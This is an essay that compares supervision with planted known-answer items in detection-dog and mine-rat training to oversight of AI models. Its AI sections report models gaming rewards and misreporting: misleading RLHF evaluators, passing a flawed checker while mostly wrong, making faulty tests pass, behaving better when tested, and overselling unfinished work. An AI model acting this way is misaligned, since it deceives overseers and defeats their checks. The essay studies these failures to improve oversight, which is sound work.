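# Known-answer checks in detection-dog work and AI oversight

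## Why unchecked answers are a training problem

A known-answer check is a way to supervise work that the supervisor mostly cannot verify. The supervisor mixes planted items, which are tasks whose correct answer or conduct the supervisor already knows, into the ordinary work and judges, rewards or corrects the worker on them. Trainers of detection dogs, and of the rats that sniff out landmines and tuberculosis, depend on planted items because much of what their animals report in the field is never confirmed. AI developers have a similar reason to use them, since their models produce more work, and harder work, than people can check.

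The difficulty is easiest to see on a minefield. APOPO, a Belgian organisation with its headquarters in Tanzania, trains giant African pouched rats to search for mines. A rat in a harness moves along a rope between two trainers, and when it smells explosive it stops and scratches or bites at the ground. On the training field, where the Tanzanian military buried more than 1,500 defused mines, the trainers have a record of every position. They reward a scratch within a metre of a mine with a click from a hand-held clicker and a mouthful of banana, and they don't reward scratches anywhere else. No such record exists for a real minefield. When the rat scratches there, the trainer has no way of knowing whether it is right, as Poling, Weetjens and colleagues explain in *Teaching Giant African Pouched Rats to Find Landmines* (2010). A deminer with a metal detector will check the spot after the rat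 has moved on, but the trainer has to decide whether to reward the rat before then.

Suppose a language model writes a thousand research reports a month for an organisation whose one expert has time to check ten of them properly. If fifty of the thousand contain a serious mistake, the expert will find one about every two months. The other 990 get a quick read or an automatic score, and somebody has to decide whether the model should learn from that score. More experts could check more reports, but if they all had the same blind spot, they would approve the same wrong ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of the safety research done by AI systems has no clear criteria of success and that human judgement of it is systematically flawed. Deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a larger one is a task of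 this sort.

### The four outcomes of a detection task

A patch of ground either holds a target or does not, and the animal either alerts or does not. That gives four outcomes.

| | Target present | No target present |
|---|---|---|
| **Animal alerts** | Hit | False alert |
| **Animal does not alert** | Miss | Correct all-clear |

A missed mine can injure a deminer or a civilian. A false alert leads to an unnecessary search, and Poling and colleagues add that it may make deminers careless. Trainers therefore keep two separate rates, the hit rate (hits divided by targets present) and the false-alert rate (false alerts divided by places without a target). How far to trust a particular alert also depends on prevalence, the share of searches or samples that contain a target. If an animal has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alert rate of 5%, and 50 of 1,000 samples are positive, it will give 45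 correct alerts and about 48 false ones.

A known positive is a planted item that contains the target, so the result is either a hit or a miss. A known negative, or blank, contains no target, so the result is either a false alert or a correct all-clear. An overseer who plants only positives cannot tell a skilled dog from one that alerts at everything.

A correct all-clear is awkward to reward. Sargisson and McLean (2010), in *The Effect of Reinforcement Rate Variations on Hits and False Alarms*, worked with dogs that sniff filters holding air from ground where there may be mines. They explain that trainers usually don't reward a correct all-clear because the dog just walks past the filter, so there is no distinct act for a reward to follow. A dog that earns food only by alerting might start to alert too readily, though their experiment did not bear this out. A model that reviews code for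 security flaws can be right or wrong in the same ways. An engineer can test a reported flaw by trying to exploit it, but would have to redo the review to confirm a report of "no flaws found".

### What the overseer's choice teaches

In animal training, a reward is something that follows a behaviour and makes it more frequent. Reinforcement learning applies this idea to software. A model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In both cases, correctness affects what the dog or model learns only through the reward. When nobody has verified an answer, an overseer can reward it for looking right, give no reward, or set it aside and judge the dog or model only on planted items with known answers.

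Rewarding an answer because it seems plausible can reinforce a mistake. In *Reinforcement for Operational Mine Detection Rats*, Mahoney, Cox and colleagues (2013) point out that rewarding a rat's unconfirmed scratch may strengthen accurate or inaccurate responding, depending on whether a mine is there. A rat can do little to make a wrong scratch more persuasive than a right one, but training can change the tone, layout and apparent confidence of a language model's answers, as well as the kind of error that remains.

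*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a test of this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward stands in for human approval. Evaluators approved more of the model's answers after training, but those answers were not necessarily more correct. On programming tasks, the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and they became more likely to accept an incorrect program as correct.

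Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) demonstrates this in a small experiment. A model had to replace the digits of a sequence according to given rules, but the automatic checker checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint that was right in its last two digits and wrong before them, so a model that copied the hint would pass. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct answers (30%), wrong answers that the checker accepts (30%) and answers that it rejects (40%), then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning on the checker's verdicts. On test prompts, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

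Let *p* be the share of answers that the checker accepts, and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the share of all answers that are correct is *p*(1 − *q*), while the reward depends only on *p*. Suppose *p* rises from 60% to 80% while *q* rises from 30% to 50%. The reward rises by a third, but the share of correct answers falls from 42% to 40%. In general, correctness falls whenever *p* times the rate at which *q* rises exceeds (1 − *q*) times the rate at which *p* rises. The first product is the correctness lost as errors make up more of the accepted answers, and the second is the correctness gained as the checker accepts more answers.

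Moya and colleagues also prove a result that matters more to an overseer. A monitor that reads only the training records cannot tell whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong. The checker gives the same rewards in both cases, so the records are statistically identical, and more logging of the same kind does not help. Information about correctness from outside the checker did help. When the researchers audited about a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, the model reached 95.2% correct.

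Reward hacking does not require a change to the model's parameters. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which a revised prompt adopted the vocabulary that an automated judge scored more highly. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

Careful reviewers will catch some errors, and training will then remove those. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the remaining errors will be concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to notice. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 Redwood Research essay, Ryan Greenblatt reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold unfinished work, mostly on large tasks and on those that a program cannot easily check. Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is how developers grade such tasks during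 training. This is one heavy user's experience of models that Anthropic has since replaced, and the cause is a conjecture, but the pattern is what we would expect if Bowkis and colleagues are right.

Withholding rewards avoids rewarding errors, but it cannot go on for long with an animal. A trained behaviour weakens once rewards stop, a process called extinction, and the animal learns that searching in that place brings no reward. *Evaluating Landmine-detection Rats in Operational Conditions* (Mahoney, Edwards and colleagues, 2014) cites an experiment in which rats' accuracy declined within three days.

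The parallel between animals and AI fails here, because a model does not lose a skill for lack of reward when its parameters are not being updated. During training, a task that never earns a reward has no direct effect on the model, so the model's behaviour on it depends on what it learned from other tasks. If the organisation in the example stops scoring the reports its expert cannot check, the model will write them using habits, good and bad, that it learned from the scored work.

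Planted items are the remaining option. APOPO begins each working day by leading every rat across an area that holds a defused mine. A rat that signals the mine by scratching gets food and goes to work. That food, together with rewards on a practice minefield in the same country, keeps the rat searching during the hours when its scratches go unrewarded. The trainer rewards only answers known to be right. Strictly, though, the rat has learned to do well where the trainer knows the answer.

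Much AI research instead tries to make the hard answers checkable. Scalable oversight is the general name for methods of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot directly evaluate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to Amodei and colleagues, who in 2016 described the problem of using limited human oversight effectively in training, and to Bowman and colleagues, who in 2022 stressed systems that may outperform their supervisors. Some proposals break a difficult judgement into parts that a person can assess. Others have two models debate, so that the person has to settle only the point that decides the argument. The paper reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using such protocols in production. Planting items with known answers is less demanding, because the overseer leaves the hard answers unverified and reasons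 from the known ones.

### Four designs and what each requires

An ordinary known-answer task requires knowing the correct answer in advance. In filter work, trainers can mix filters from known mines and from ground known to be clean with the operational ones. Sargisson and McLean count this as a main advantage over searching in the field. For a model that writes research reports, the equivalent might be a question that researchers have settled too recently for the answer to appear in the model's training data.

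An overseer can use a canary task without being able to solve the problem, because they need to know only that no honest answer can pass. This makes canaries attractive where the work is hard. *Truthgate* (2026) defines an impossible coding task as one where no solution that follows the specification passes the visible tests. A tester can make one by changing a single expected value in the test file. In the experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), an honest agent could solve the problem and fail the faulty test, or write "ABORT" and report the fault. A cheating agent made the test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong value the test expected. A pass indicates cheating, unless the task leaked or the grader is faulty.

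In a honeypot, the overseer tests a model's conduct by planting a tempting chance to misbehave, such as a hard mathematics problem with the answer key in a folder the model has been told not to open. The overseer must know what the right conduct is and be able to see whether the model departed from it, but need not know whether the final answer is correct. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines difficult assignments in mathematical research, office work, coding and other fields with opportunities to cheat.

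A spot check is a costly review of a sample of real outputs. It requires no answer in advance, only a way to find the truth afterwards. An expert who reads ten reports in a thousand is making spot checks. APOPO went much further in Mozambique in 2009 and 2010, when its staff took metal detectors over every area the rats had searched, even where no rat had alerted. At the time of writing, Poling and colleagues knew of no missed mine. The rat's behaviour can't influence a metal detector's reading, but an expert reading a report may share the misjudgement that produced it.

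### Measuring and training

A check can estimate how often the system errs, and it can change how the system behaves. APOPO's morning mine does both to some extent, since the rat's response helps to decide whether it works that day, and the food strengthens the response. An estimate requires enough items, of a kind and difficulty that match the real work, but no consequence for the worker. Training requires consequences that come often enough to affect behavior, and it may benefit from items deliberately chosen to be unrepresentative of the real work. When Mahoney and colleagues tested their rats on spots scented with explosive, they gave no food on test days, put four rewarded days between tests, and left the rewarded days out of the results.

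Every use of planted items assumes that behaviour on them resembles behaviour on the rest of the work. Poling and colleagues show how this assumption can fail without anyone noticing. A rat might learn to respond to the smell of a mine's plastic case combined with that of the training field's red clay. It would then perform excellently on that field but miss mines in other soil. An AI model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result.

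Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure how well good conduct carries over to a task on which nobody can evaluate performance. Where a reliable review exists, spot checks avoid this problem because they examine the real work, provided that the overseer picks the sample at random and the system cannot predict the choice. For the reports that even the expert misjudges, the overseer has only the planted items and an argument for why they should be representative.

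## Blind tests with searches known to be empty

A planted target tests a dog's nose only if the dog has no easier way to find it. Detection dogs work with handlers, who decide where to search, watch the dog and report a find. A handler who knows the hiding place might slow down beside it, and a dog can learn to use that cue. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements by the people around it. DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, note that even Oskar Pfungst, who discovered this, had trouble suppressing the cues. Testers therefore keep the answer from the handler, and sometimes from everyone in the room, and leave some searches empty.

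### Setting up and scoring a test

The *Standard for Training and Certification of Canine Detection of Explosives* (2021), usually called Standard 092, is the written procedure for explosives dogs in the United States. It comes from the Standards Board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS). The main terms also appear in the lexicon of OSAC, a group of committees that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up to improve forensic standards. NIST's entries for *Blank* and *False Alert* agree with the meanings given earlier.

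In a single-blind assessment, the evaluator knows the answer and the team does not. In a double-blind assessment, neither the assessor nor the handler knows where the target is or whether there is one, according to NIST's *Double-Blind Assessment*. Standard 092 extends this to anyone else present with the team.

The preparation has to be clean, because a dog may smell a trace of explosive that a tester has carried to the wrong box. In *Explosive detection canines in the field*, Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025) ran the standard's searches with working teams. They weighed out one explosive at a time, sealed each type in its own metal can and wiped the surface with alcohol before starting the next. They stored the blanks and distractors separately. Distractors are smells the dog should ignore, such as food, soap or latex gloves.

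Testers following the standard hide the targets out of sight at least 30 minutes before the first search, so the odour has time to spread. If they have to move a target, they stop using the old spot. Where possible, they first walk a dog that is not taking the test through the area, so that the first candidate doesn't have the advantage of searching it free of other dogs' scent. The standard also sets the mix of targets and known negatives.

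| Search | Minimum size | Targets | Known negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odour recognition test | 18 identical containers | At least 6 | At least 6 different distractors |
| Baggage or parcels | 10 items | At least 2, and no more than 1 per 5 items | All the other items, at least one with a distractor |
| Rooms | 3 rooms | No more than 1 per room | At least one empty room |
| Vehicles | 10 vehicles | No more than 1 per 5 vehicles | All the other vehicles |

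The assessor tells the handler the limits of the search area and the rules, but not how many targets there are or where they are. Before starting, the handler must state what the dog's final response looks like, such as sitting or staring, which makes it harder to reinterpret an ambiguous movement later. The handler then watches for that response and either calls an alert at a particular place or declares the area clear. In DeChant and colleagues' tests, the handler raised a hand and said "alert", and the experimenter immediately said whether the call was right. The experimenter did not mention missed targets until the study was over.

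For a double-blind test, one person can hide the items, write down their positions and leave with the record before the team and the assessor arrive. The assessor either compares the team's calls with the record after the search or asks someone outside the search area whether each call is correct. Pest Management Professional's *The benefits of randomized double blind testing for detector dogs* recommends choosing both the number of hides and their positions at random. Otherwise, a handler could learn that a particular tester always hides two items and use that knowledge during the search.

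To pass, a team must find at least 90% of the targets and keep its false-alert rate to 10% or less. In the non-operational odour recognition test, where the containers stand in a controlled setting, it must find every target. Karpinsky and colleagues calculated the false-alert rate by dividing the number of false alerts by the number of blanks and distractors. This works well for a row of boxes, but in an open room a dog can respond almost anywhere, so nobody can count the places it correctly ignored. Lazarowski, Krichbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research*, suggest instead reporting the share of alerts that are correct.

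The standard treats field results differently. If a dog alerts on a real search and the handler finds nothing, the dog may have smelled a residue that no instrument can detect, or it may have been wrong. The standard calls such an alert a "non-productive response" and forbids organisations to count unconfirmed outcomes when they judge a team's proficiency. Confirmed finds may count, but they don't include misses, so an organisation still has to plant targets to measure a hit rate.

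The standard has weaker requirements for blinding than for blanks. A team must take some double-blind assessments, but the standard only recommends taking one every six months and making at least one part of a certification double-blind. A team can therefore earn certification with an assessor in the room who knows every answer.

### Why some searches must be empty

Few real teams alert at everything, but a test in which every search holds a target also rewards subtler versions of that behaviour. If every row of ten boxes holds exactly one target, a dog that reaches the last box without alerting can correctly alert there without smelling anything. Lazarowski and colleagues report that dogs tend to give false alerts at the last position. They relay several remedies, including a circle of boxes with no obvious end and rows that may contain no target.

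If every row of ten boxes holds one target, a dog that has correctly passed nine boxes can alert at the tenth without smelling it. Leaving half the rows blank lowers the probability that the tenth box holds the target from certainty to 1 in 11, so the dog has to smell the box to know.

*Detection Canine Training Philosophies from an Engineer* (Good, 2019) recommends few targets in each scenario, and none in some, so that the handler does not come to expect a find. WSIU, a public broadcaster, reported on a tester named Helfers who used dice to decide where to hide drugs. At one certification event, because of the dice rolls, several searches in a row had no drugs to find, and some new teams failed. Helfers thought the handlers had "overworked" the car because they couldn't accept that it was empty.

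Blanks are also the only way to measure the false-alert rate, which matters most when targets are rare. Suppose a dog has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alert rate of 5%, and only 1% of its searches hold a target. In 10,000 searches, it finds 90 of the 100 targets and gives 495 false alerts in the 9,900 empty searches. Only 90 of its 585 alerts, about 15%, are correct. If *r* is the prevalence, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alert rate, the share of alerts that are correct is *rh* / (*rh* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

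The same dog would look much better in a certification test. With two targets among ten bags, the prevalence is 20% and about 82% of its alerts would be correct. An assessor who reports that figure as the dog's reliability will mislead anyone who relies on the dog at an airport. The dog's detection rate and false-alert rate apply better in the field, provided that the test resembles the work, and the user can combine them with the prevalence there. At a prevalence of 1%, the false-alert rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of the alerts to be correct.

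Whether 15% is good enough depends on what an alert leads to. Dunham (2019), in a presentation on certification, notes that when a dog searches checked luggage, missing a bomb can destroy the plane, while a false alert means isolating a bag and perhaps delaying the flight. All-clears from the dog in the example are right 99.9% of the time, mostly because bombs are rare. The balance is different for a drug dog, because a false alert can expose an innocent person to a search. In a 2025 ballot draft of its standard for drug dogs, the AAFS Standards Board warns that a dog team's result alone is not enough to charge someone.

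### What a clean record proves

Suppose a dog searches 20 blanks and gives no false alert. If its true false-alert rate is *f*, and the searches are independent, the probability of that record is (1 − *f*)²⁰. This is 36% for a dog with a rate of 5%, and 12% for a dog with a rate of 10%, the most that Standard 092 allows. The probability falls to 5% when *f* is about 14%, so at 95% confidence, the clean record rules out only rates above about 14%.

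For *n* blanks, the bound is the *f* that solves (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *f* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *f* is close to −*f*, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Blanks with no false alert | Exact upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
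| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

A tester would need about 330 blanks without a false alert to show that a dog's false-alert rate is below the 0.9% in the airport example. With 20 blanks, a single false alert raises the upper bound on the rate from 14% to about 22%. Similarly, a dog that finds all 20 targets in a test could still have a miss rate as high as 14%, and a language model that reviews 20 programs known to be sound and reports no flaws could still have a false-alert rate as high as 14%.

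Some certification rules set a very low minimum for blank searches. The Global Forensic and Justice Center's *K9 Certification Guidelines* recommend at least one blank area or item. One blank might expose a team that alerts everywhere, but if the team correctly calls it clear, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alert rate is still 95%.

Dunham uses the binomial distribution to work out how many targets and blanks a test needs. Suppose a test has ten targets and a team must find at least nine. A team with a true hit rate of 90% will pass 74% of the time, and one with a true hit rate of 80% will pass 38% of the time. A tester needs many more targets to tell those two teams apart, whatever the pass mark.

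These formulas treat every blank as an independent draw from the same population. Twenty boxes in one room on one afternoon are weaker evidence than 20 searches on different days, because a quirk of the room or the packaging can affect all 20 boxes. The false-alert rate also depends on the kind of blank. In Karpinsky and colleagues' realistic scenarios, teams gave false alerts on 14% of the distractors and 8% of the plain blanks. Among the distractors, a Sharpie marker drew the most false alerts, and the anti-static bags used to store explosives also drew many. Trainers often label their containers with Sharpies, so some dogs had probably learned the smell of the training kit along with that of explosive.

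A blank search should contain everything that a search with a target contains, except the target itself. Handlers interviewed for *Insights from the field* (Sucher, Medrano and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of blank the hardest. One wanted testers to list gloves, tape and other packaging separately from ordinary distractors such as food. Several asked for a list of possible distractors in advance. Sucher and colleagues point out that trainers could then teach dogs to ignore the items on the list without making them any better at ignoring other smells.

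### Evidence that handlers influence the result

Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) ran the best-known experiment on handlers' beliefs. As DeChant and colleagues describe it, the researchers told police dog handlers that a marker showed where a target scent was. There was no target anywhere, though the researchers had left distractors in some places. Every alert was therefore false, and handlers called more of them where they believed there was a target.

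Many handlers disliked the result. According to WSIU, Lit later called the study "a real career-ender", and some handlers don't think unconscious cueing is possible. The experiment may exaggerate the size of the problem, because handlers on a real search don't normally have a researcher telling them where the drugs are. But a tip-off or a nervous driver can also create an expectation, and the experiment shows that a strong expectation can affect the outcome of a search.

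DeChant and colleagues raise a different difficulty, which is that the researchers recorded the handlers' calls without observing the dogs directly. The handlers may have cued their dogs to alert, or they may have mistaken ordinary sniffing for alerts. A trainer needs to know which happened because the remedies differ, but the distinction doesn't matter to someone who relies on the team, since the handler's call decides what happens next.

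DeChant and colleagues tried a more realistic version with 20 professional teams and 39 sport teams. Each team searched three areas, usually rooms of about 83 square metres. The first two areas held one target each, and the third held only plastic gloves as a distractor. The experimenters told about half the handlers that there were exactly two targets and that one room was empty. They told the others only that there were three areas to search.

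In the empty area, 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the sport teams gave a false alert. Knowing that one room was empty made no detectable difference to these rates. However, sport teams that didn't know this spent 69 seconds longer in the empty area than those that did, and their dogs looked back at the handler about three times as often. Eight informed sport handlers had already found both targets and so could have deduced that the last room was empty, but two of them still called an alert there.

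What handlers believe may still matter. In a questionnaire after the searches, the two groups reported the same expectation of a target in the third area, so the instructions may not have changed their beliefs. Many teams had also missed an earlier target, which would leave an informed handler thinking that there was still one to find. With ten professional teams in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference.

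The videos show that when a team missed a target, the professional dogs had still sniffed at it for about 9.5 seconds longer than at a comparable spot, and the sport dogs for about 3 seconds longer. The dogs had apparently noticed something but had not given an alert that the handler could read. Among sport teams, false alerts came on average 20 seconds later in the search than hits did. DeChant and colleagues suggest that after searching for a while without success, a dog may alert to try to earn a reward.

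The same researchers asked handlers how often they trained with blanks and under double-blind conditions, and found no link between either practice and performance. But the sample was small, and the handlers reported their habits from memory, perhaps with some idea of what the researchers hoped to hear.

In a second experiment, 53 of the teams did one single-blind and one double-blind search, and their accuracy was statistically similar. But the "double-blind" searches would not have met the definition in Standard 092, because the experimenter knew where the target was and stayed in the room, facing a wall. The experimenter was also a researcher familiar with unintentional cueing, and so may have given few cues in either condition. Each search contained a target, so the comparison provides little evidence about false alerts in empty areas.

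Certification records suggest the opposite. Quigley-McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Strengthening operational performance in canine detection teams with double-blind certification testing*, analysed annual narcotics tests of 133 teams from 2012 to 2017, covering 667 first attempts and 132 second attempts.

| Search | Passed single-blind | Passed double-blind |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 94% | 72% |
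| Luggage | 100% | 88% |

For vehicles, the failure rate rose from 6% to 28%. One explanation is that evaluators who knew the answer had been helping, perhaps by tensing up or moving when the dog reached the right place. The Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour analysts, presents this as the reason for the change, but the pass rates alone cannot establish it. Many teams that failed a double-blind test passed on a second attempt, so some may have failed at first because they were not used to searching without knowing how many targets to expect. Either way, the single-blind pass rate was a poor guide to how teams would do when nobody present knew the answer, as is usual in the field.

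The evidence supports double-blind testing more firmly than it supports any particular account of cueing. DeChant and colleagues show that a careful evaluator can run a single-blind search without an obvious effect on accuracy, but an organisation cannot easily check that each of its evaluators is that careful. It is easier to send the person who knows the answer out of the room, which also prevents later disputes about whether that person influenced the result.

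### Explosives teams tested against the standard

Karpinsky and colleagues tested whether Standard 092 predicts performance in realistic work. They recruited 56 teams from police forces, government and private companies at three sites in the United States. Over two days, the teams did the standard's searches and some harder scenarios. The researchers call this a black-box study because it measures how often teams get the right answer without explaining how they reach it.

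None of the 54 teams that completed at least one full day would have passed. The best team found 88% of the targets, just short of the required 90%, with a false-alert rate of 6%. Seven others found more than 70%, and the remaining 46 did worse. Across all the standard's searches, teams found 41% of the targets at the first site, 62% at the second and 44% at the third.

The second site also had the highest false-alert rate. It was 13% on the standard's searches, excluding the odour recognition test, compared with 6% and 9% at the other sites. Karpinsky and colleagues suggest that teams there may have been readier to call an alert, which raises both the hit rate and the false-alert rate. Without searches known to be empty, the researchers would have seen only the higher hit rate.

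These were working dogs, and certification is common in the field. Of the explosives-dog handlers who answered Sucher and colleagues' survey, 74% had a dog with a national certification, but only 14% had certified one under Standard 092. Karpinsky and colleagues note that another programme sets a similar pass mark, at 91.6%, and that some other certifications use smaller search areas or leave out the odour recognition test. Pass marks are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what each test requires.

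Unfamiliar materials explain part of the result. Four of the six required explosives are hard to obtain, and some teams may encounter them only once or twice a year. At the first site, the detection rate for one explosive rose from 28% on the first day to 74% on the second, and the rate for another rose from 8% to 50%. Parcels were also a problem, and many handlers said they did not normally train with closed boxes. When the researchers taped the boxes shut, only 5% of teams found a particular explosive on the first day, and 67% found it on the second. At a site where the boxes had no tape, the figures were 70% and 100%.

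Other causes are possible, including heat, fatigue and nerves. At the third site, performance was no better on the second day. The tests were single-blind, so the evaluators may have given unintentional cues. But cues that drew a team towards a target would have raised its score, so they are unlikely to explain so many failures. Lauryn DeGreeff, one of the researchers, told FIU News in *New study reveals gaps in bomb sniffing dog training resources* that the standard was not too high and that handlers needed more support.

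Teams that did better on the standard's searches generally did better in the realistic scenarios too. But two teams found between 36% and 50% of the targets in the standard's searches and 80% and 100% in the scenarios. The overall relationship is encouraging for using planted items to predict field performance, although the scenarios also used planted items, and targets were much more common than in most real searches.

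*Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches* (2026) suggests that some of the weaknesses are easy to fix. Dogs in the experiment found more explosives in sealed parcels after less than a day of structured training. However, most of them also needed extra practice at recognising TNT, and repetition may have helped, so the researchers could not attribute the whole gain to the parcel training.

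Long runs of empty searches are harder to reproduce. One handler told Sucher and colleagues about checking some 500 cars, all blank, and said it was difficult to create anything similar in training. Standard 092 requires a variety of blank searches in a team's regular training but sets no number. Adding enough blank searches to match the field also gives the dog far fewer chances to earn a reward, which can weaken its willingness to search.

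## Rewarding detection animals when field finds cannot be confirmed

Trainers usually reward only finds, so a dog that correctly gives no alert at 500 cars that contain no target gets no reward. The rarer the targets are, the less a dog gains by looking for them. Handlers who can't confirm alerts in time to reward them can train the animal to keep working through long stretches without a reward, or they can plant targets in the field so that they know some alerts are correct and can reward those. To choose well, a trainer has to know which part of the animal's behaviour fails when rewards become scarce.

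### Searching and alerting

In *A laboratory model of canine search vigilance decrement, I*, Aviles-Rosa, DeChant and colleagues treat detection as a chain of two behaviours, searching and alerting. The handler's command or the sight of a familiar place starts the dog searching. If a target is there, its smell prompts an alert, such as sitting down or holding the nose still, and the alert earns food or a toy. The smell of a target has so often come just before food that it has become rewarding in itself. Psychologists call such a stimulus a conditioned reinforcer, and here it keeps the dog searching.

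Suppose targets become rare, but every alert on a target still earns food. Searching should weaken through extinction because it now seldom leads to the smell, while alerting should survive because it is still rewarded whenever the dog finds a target. Such a dog would miss a bomb because it never sniffed in the right place. A trainer who saw only the miss might think the dog had forgotten the smell of explosive, and spend weeks retraining it to recognize a smell it still knew.

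Aviles-Rosa and colleagues describe a field experiment by Gazit and others (2005) that fits this account. Explosives dogs repeatedly searched two similar paths, one with five targets and one with none. Within the first session on the empty path, the dogs spent more time walking slowly instead of trotting or running, and they later had difficulty finding an explosive there. They searched the other path as well as before. Planting one target every four sessions on the empty path did not restore the dogs' search performance there.

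### Two rooms with different numbers of targets

In 2023, the group at Texas Tech University published three linked studies of the problem. For the first, Aviles-Rosa and colleagues trained 18 mixed-breed dogs from shelters and rescue organisations to detect smokeless powder, a propellant. Each dog worked at a panel with three ports. On a target trial, one port gave off the smell of powder and the other two gave off distractor smells, such as a glove. On a blank trial, all three had distractor smells. A dog alerted by holding its nose in a port for four seconds, and gave an all-clear by sniffing all three ports and then staying out of them for four seconds. If it did neither within 45 seconds, the trial timed out and counted as an error. A computer placed the smells and scored the responses, so the person in the room did not know which port, if any, had the powder smell.

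The dogs worked in two almost identical rooms, one representing training and the other deployment. For five days, 90% of the trials in both rooms contained the target. For the next five days, the researchers cut prevalence to 10% in the "operational" room and left it at 90% in the training room. The cut reduced a dog's chances to earn food in a 40-trial session from 36 to 4.

| During the five low-prevalence days | Training room (90% targets) | Operational room (10% targets) |
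|---|---|---|
| Trials answered correctly | 92.5% | 33.4% |
| Trials ending in a timeout | 2.7% | 53.3% |
| Trials ending in a false alert | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Average time before the first sniff | 8.1 seconds | 25.8 seconds |
| Targets found | 93.6% | 46.7% |
| Targets found when the dog sniffed the right port | 97.8% | 98.1% |

The last row is the best evidence for the two-part chain. In the operational room the dogs missed more than half of the targets, but when they put their noses in the right port they almost always alerted. For 17 of the 18 dogs, accuracy fell below the researchers' standard of 85% in the first low-prevalence session. It recovered just as fast when prevalence in that room returned to 90%, averaging 95%. Dogs that had forgotten the smell could hardly have relearned it in one session. When the researchers disconnected the odour jars for a session, accuracy fell to 12%,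 so the dogs had not been relying on the click of a valve.

The 33% figure mostly reflects how often dogs failed to finish searching when there was nothing to find, because nine-tenths of the trials in the operational room were blank. For someone relying on the dog to find a bomb, the hit rate of 47% matters more.

On the same days, the same dogs still scored 93% in the training room next door, so an assessor who planted targets only there would have seen no sign of trouble. Slow starts and cursory sniffing were the strongest predictors of an error, and a handler can watch for both on a real search without knowing whether there is a target. Someone overseeing a language model that reviews code could similarly check whether it had opened every file before it reported no flaws, although opening a file is weaker evidence of attention than a dog putting its nose in a port.

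The experiment probably overstates how badly an experienced dog would do. These dogs had little training, worked off the leash and could decline to search, and prevalence fell from 90% to 10% overnight. Even so, four dogs had returned to the 85% standard without help by the fifth low-prevalence session.

### The unrewarded all-clear

In all the Texas Tech experiments, dogs earned no food for a correct all-clear, as is usual in detection training. On a blank trial, a dog could sniff all three ports and leave, or ignore the panel until time ran out. The computer scored the first response as correct and the second as an error, but the dog got no food either way.

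A dog gets food only when it finds a target. If *r* is the prevalence of targets and *h* is the probability that a full search finds a target when one is present, the dog gets food on a search with probability *rh*. With *h* at 98%, that is about 88% in the training room and about 10% in the operational room. The dog does the same work in both rooms, but its expected reward in the operational room is about one-ninth as large, and if it refuses to search there, it loses only a 10% chance of food.

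Timeouts rose far more than false alerts, which went from 3% of trials to 13%. Dogs that earned food only for finds mostly learned that searching in that room was seldom worthwhile, whereas the usual worry about rewarding only alerts is that a dog will start to alert at everything.

### Free food and a conditioned tone

If dogs get too little food in the operational room, a handler could give them more. Some handlers already give their dogs a "toy break" during a long search. DeChant, Aviles Rosa and colleagues tested this idea on the same 18 dogs in *A laboratory model of canine search vigilance decrement, II*. In the low-prevalence room, nine dogs received food after about two-thirds of the trials, regardless of what they did. The other nine received food only for finding the target.

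The free food made no significant difference to accuracy (51% with it, 43% without) and did not raise the hit rate. Dogs given free food timed out less often (23% of trials against 49%) but gave more false alerts (26% against 8%). With nine dogs in each group, neither difference was statistically significant, though both came close. We would expect both differences if food that arrives regardless of the answer encourages activity of every kind, including false alerts.

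The timing of the food seems to have mattered. The first three treated dogs received it as soon as a trial ended, and they gave false alerts on half of their trials. The researchers then added a five-second delay, and the other six treated dogs gave false alerts on 19% of trials, still more than double the rate of the untreated dogs. A handler who gives rewards on a timer would have to make sure that no reward closely followed an unconfirmed alert.

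DeChant and colleagues then tried a tone in place of food. Experiments on rats had suggested that a sound associated with food can make an animal persist at another task after rewards stop. For ten days, the treated dogs spent an hour a day in the operational room, where a 30-second tone sounded every two minutes and a feeder delivered food while it played. During the test, the tone played without food on about every second trial. Accuracy was 50% in the treated group and 47% in the control group, again not a significant difference. When the tone was on, the treated dogs gave fewer false alerts but had slightly more timeouts. They may have been looking towards the speaker, but the researchers did not score the videos to check this.

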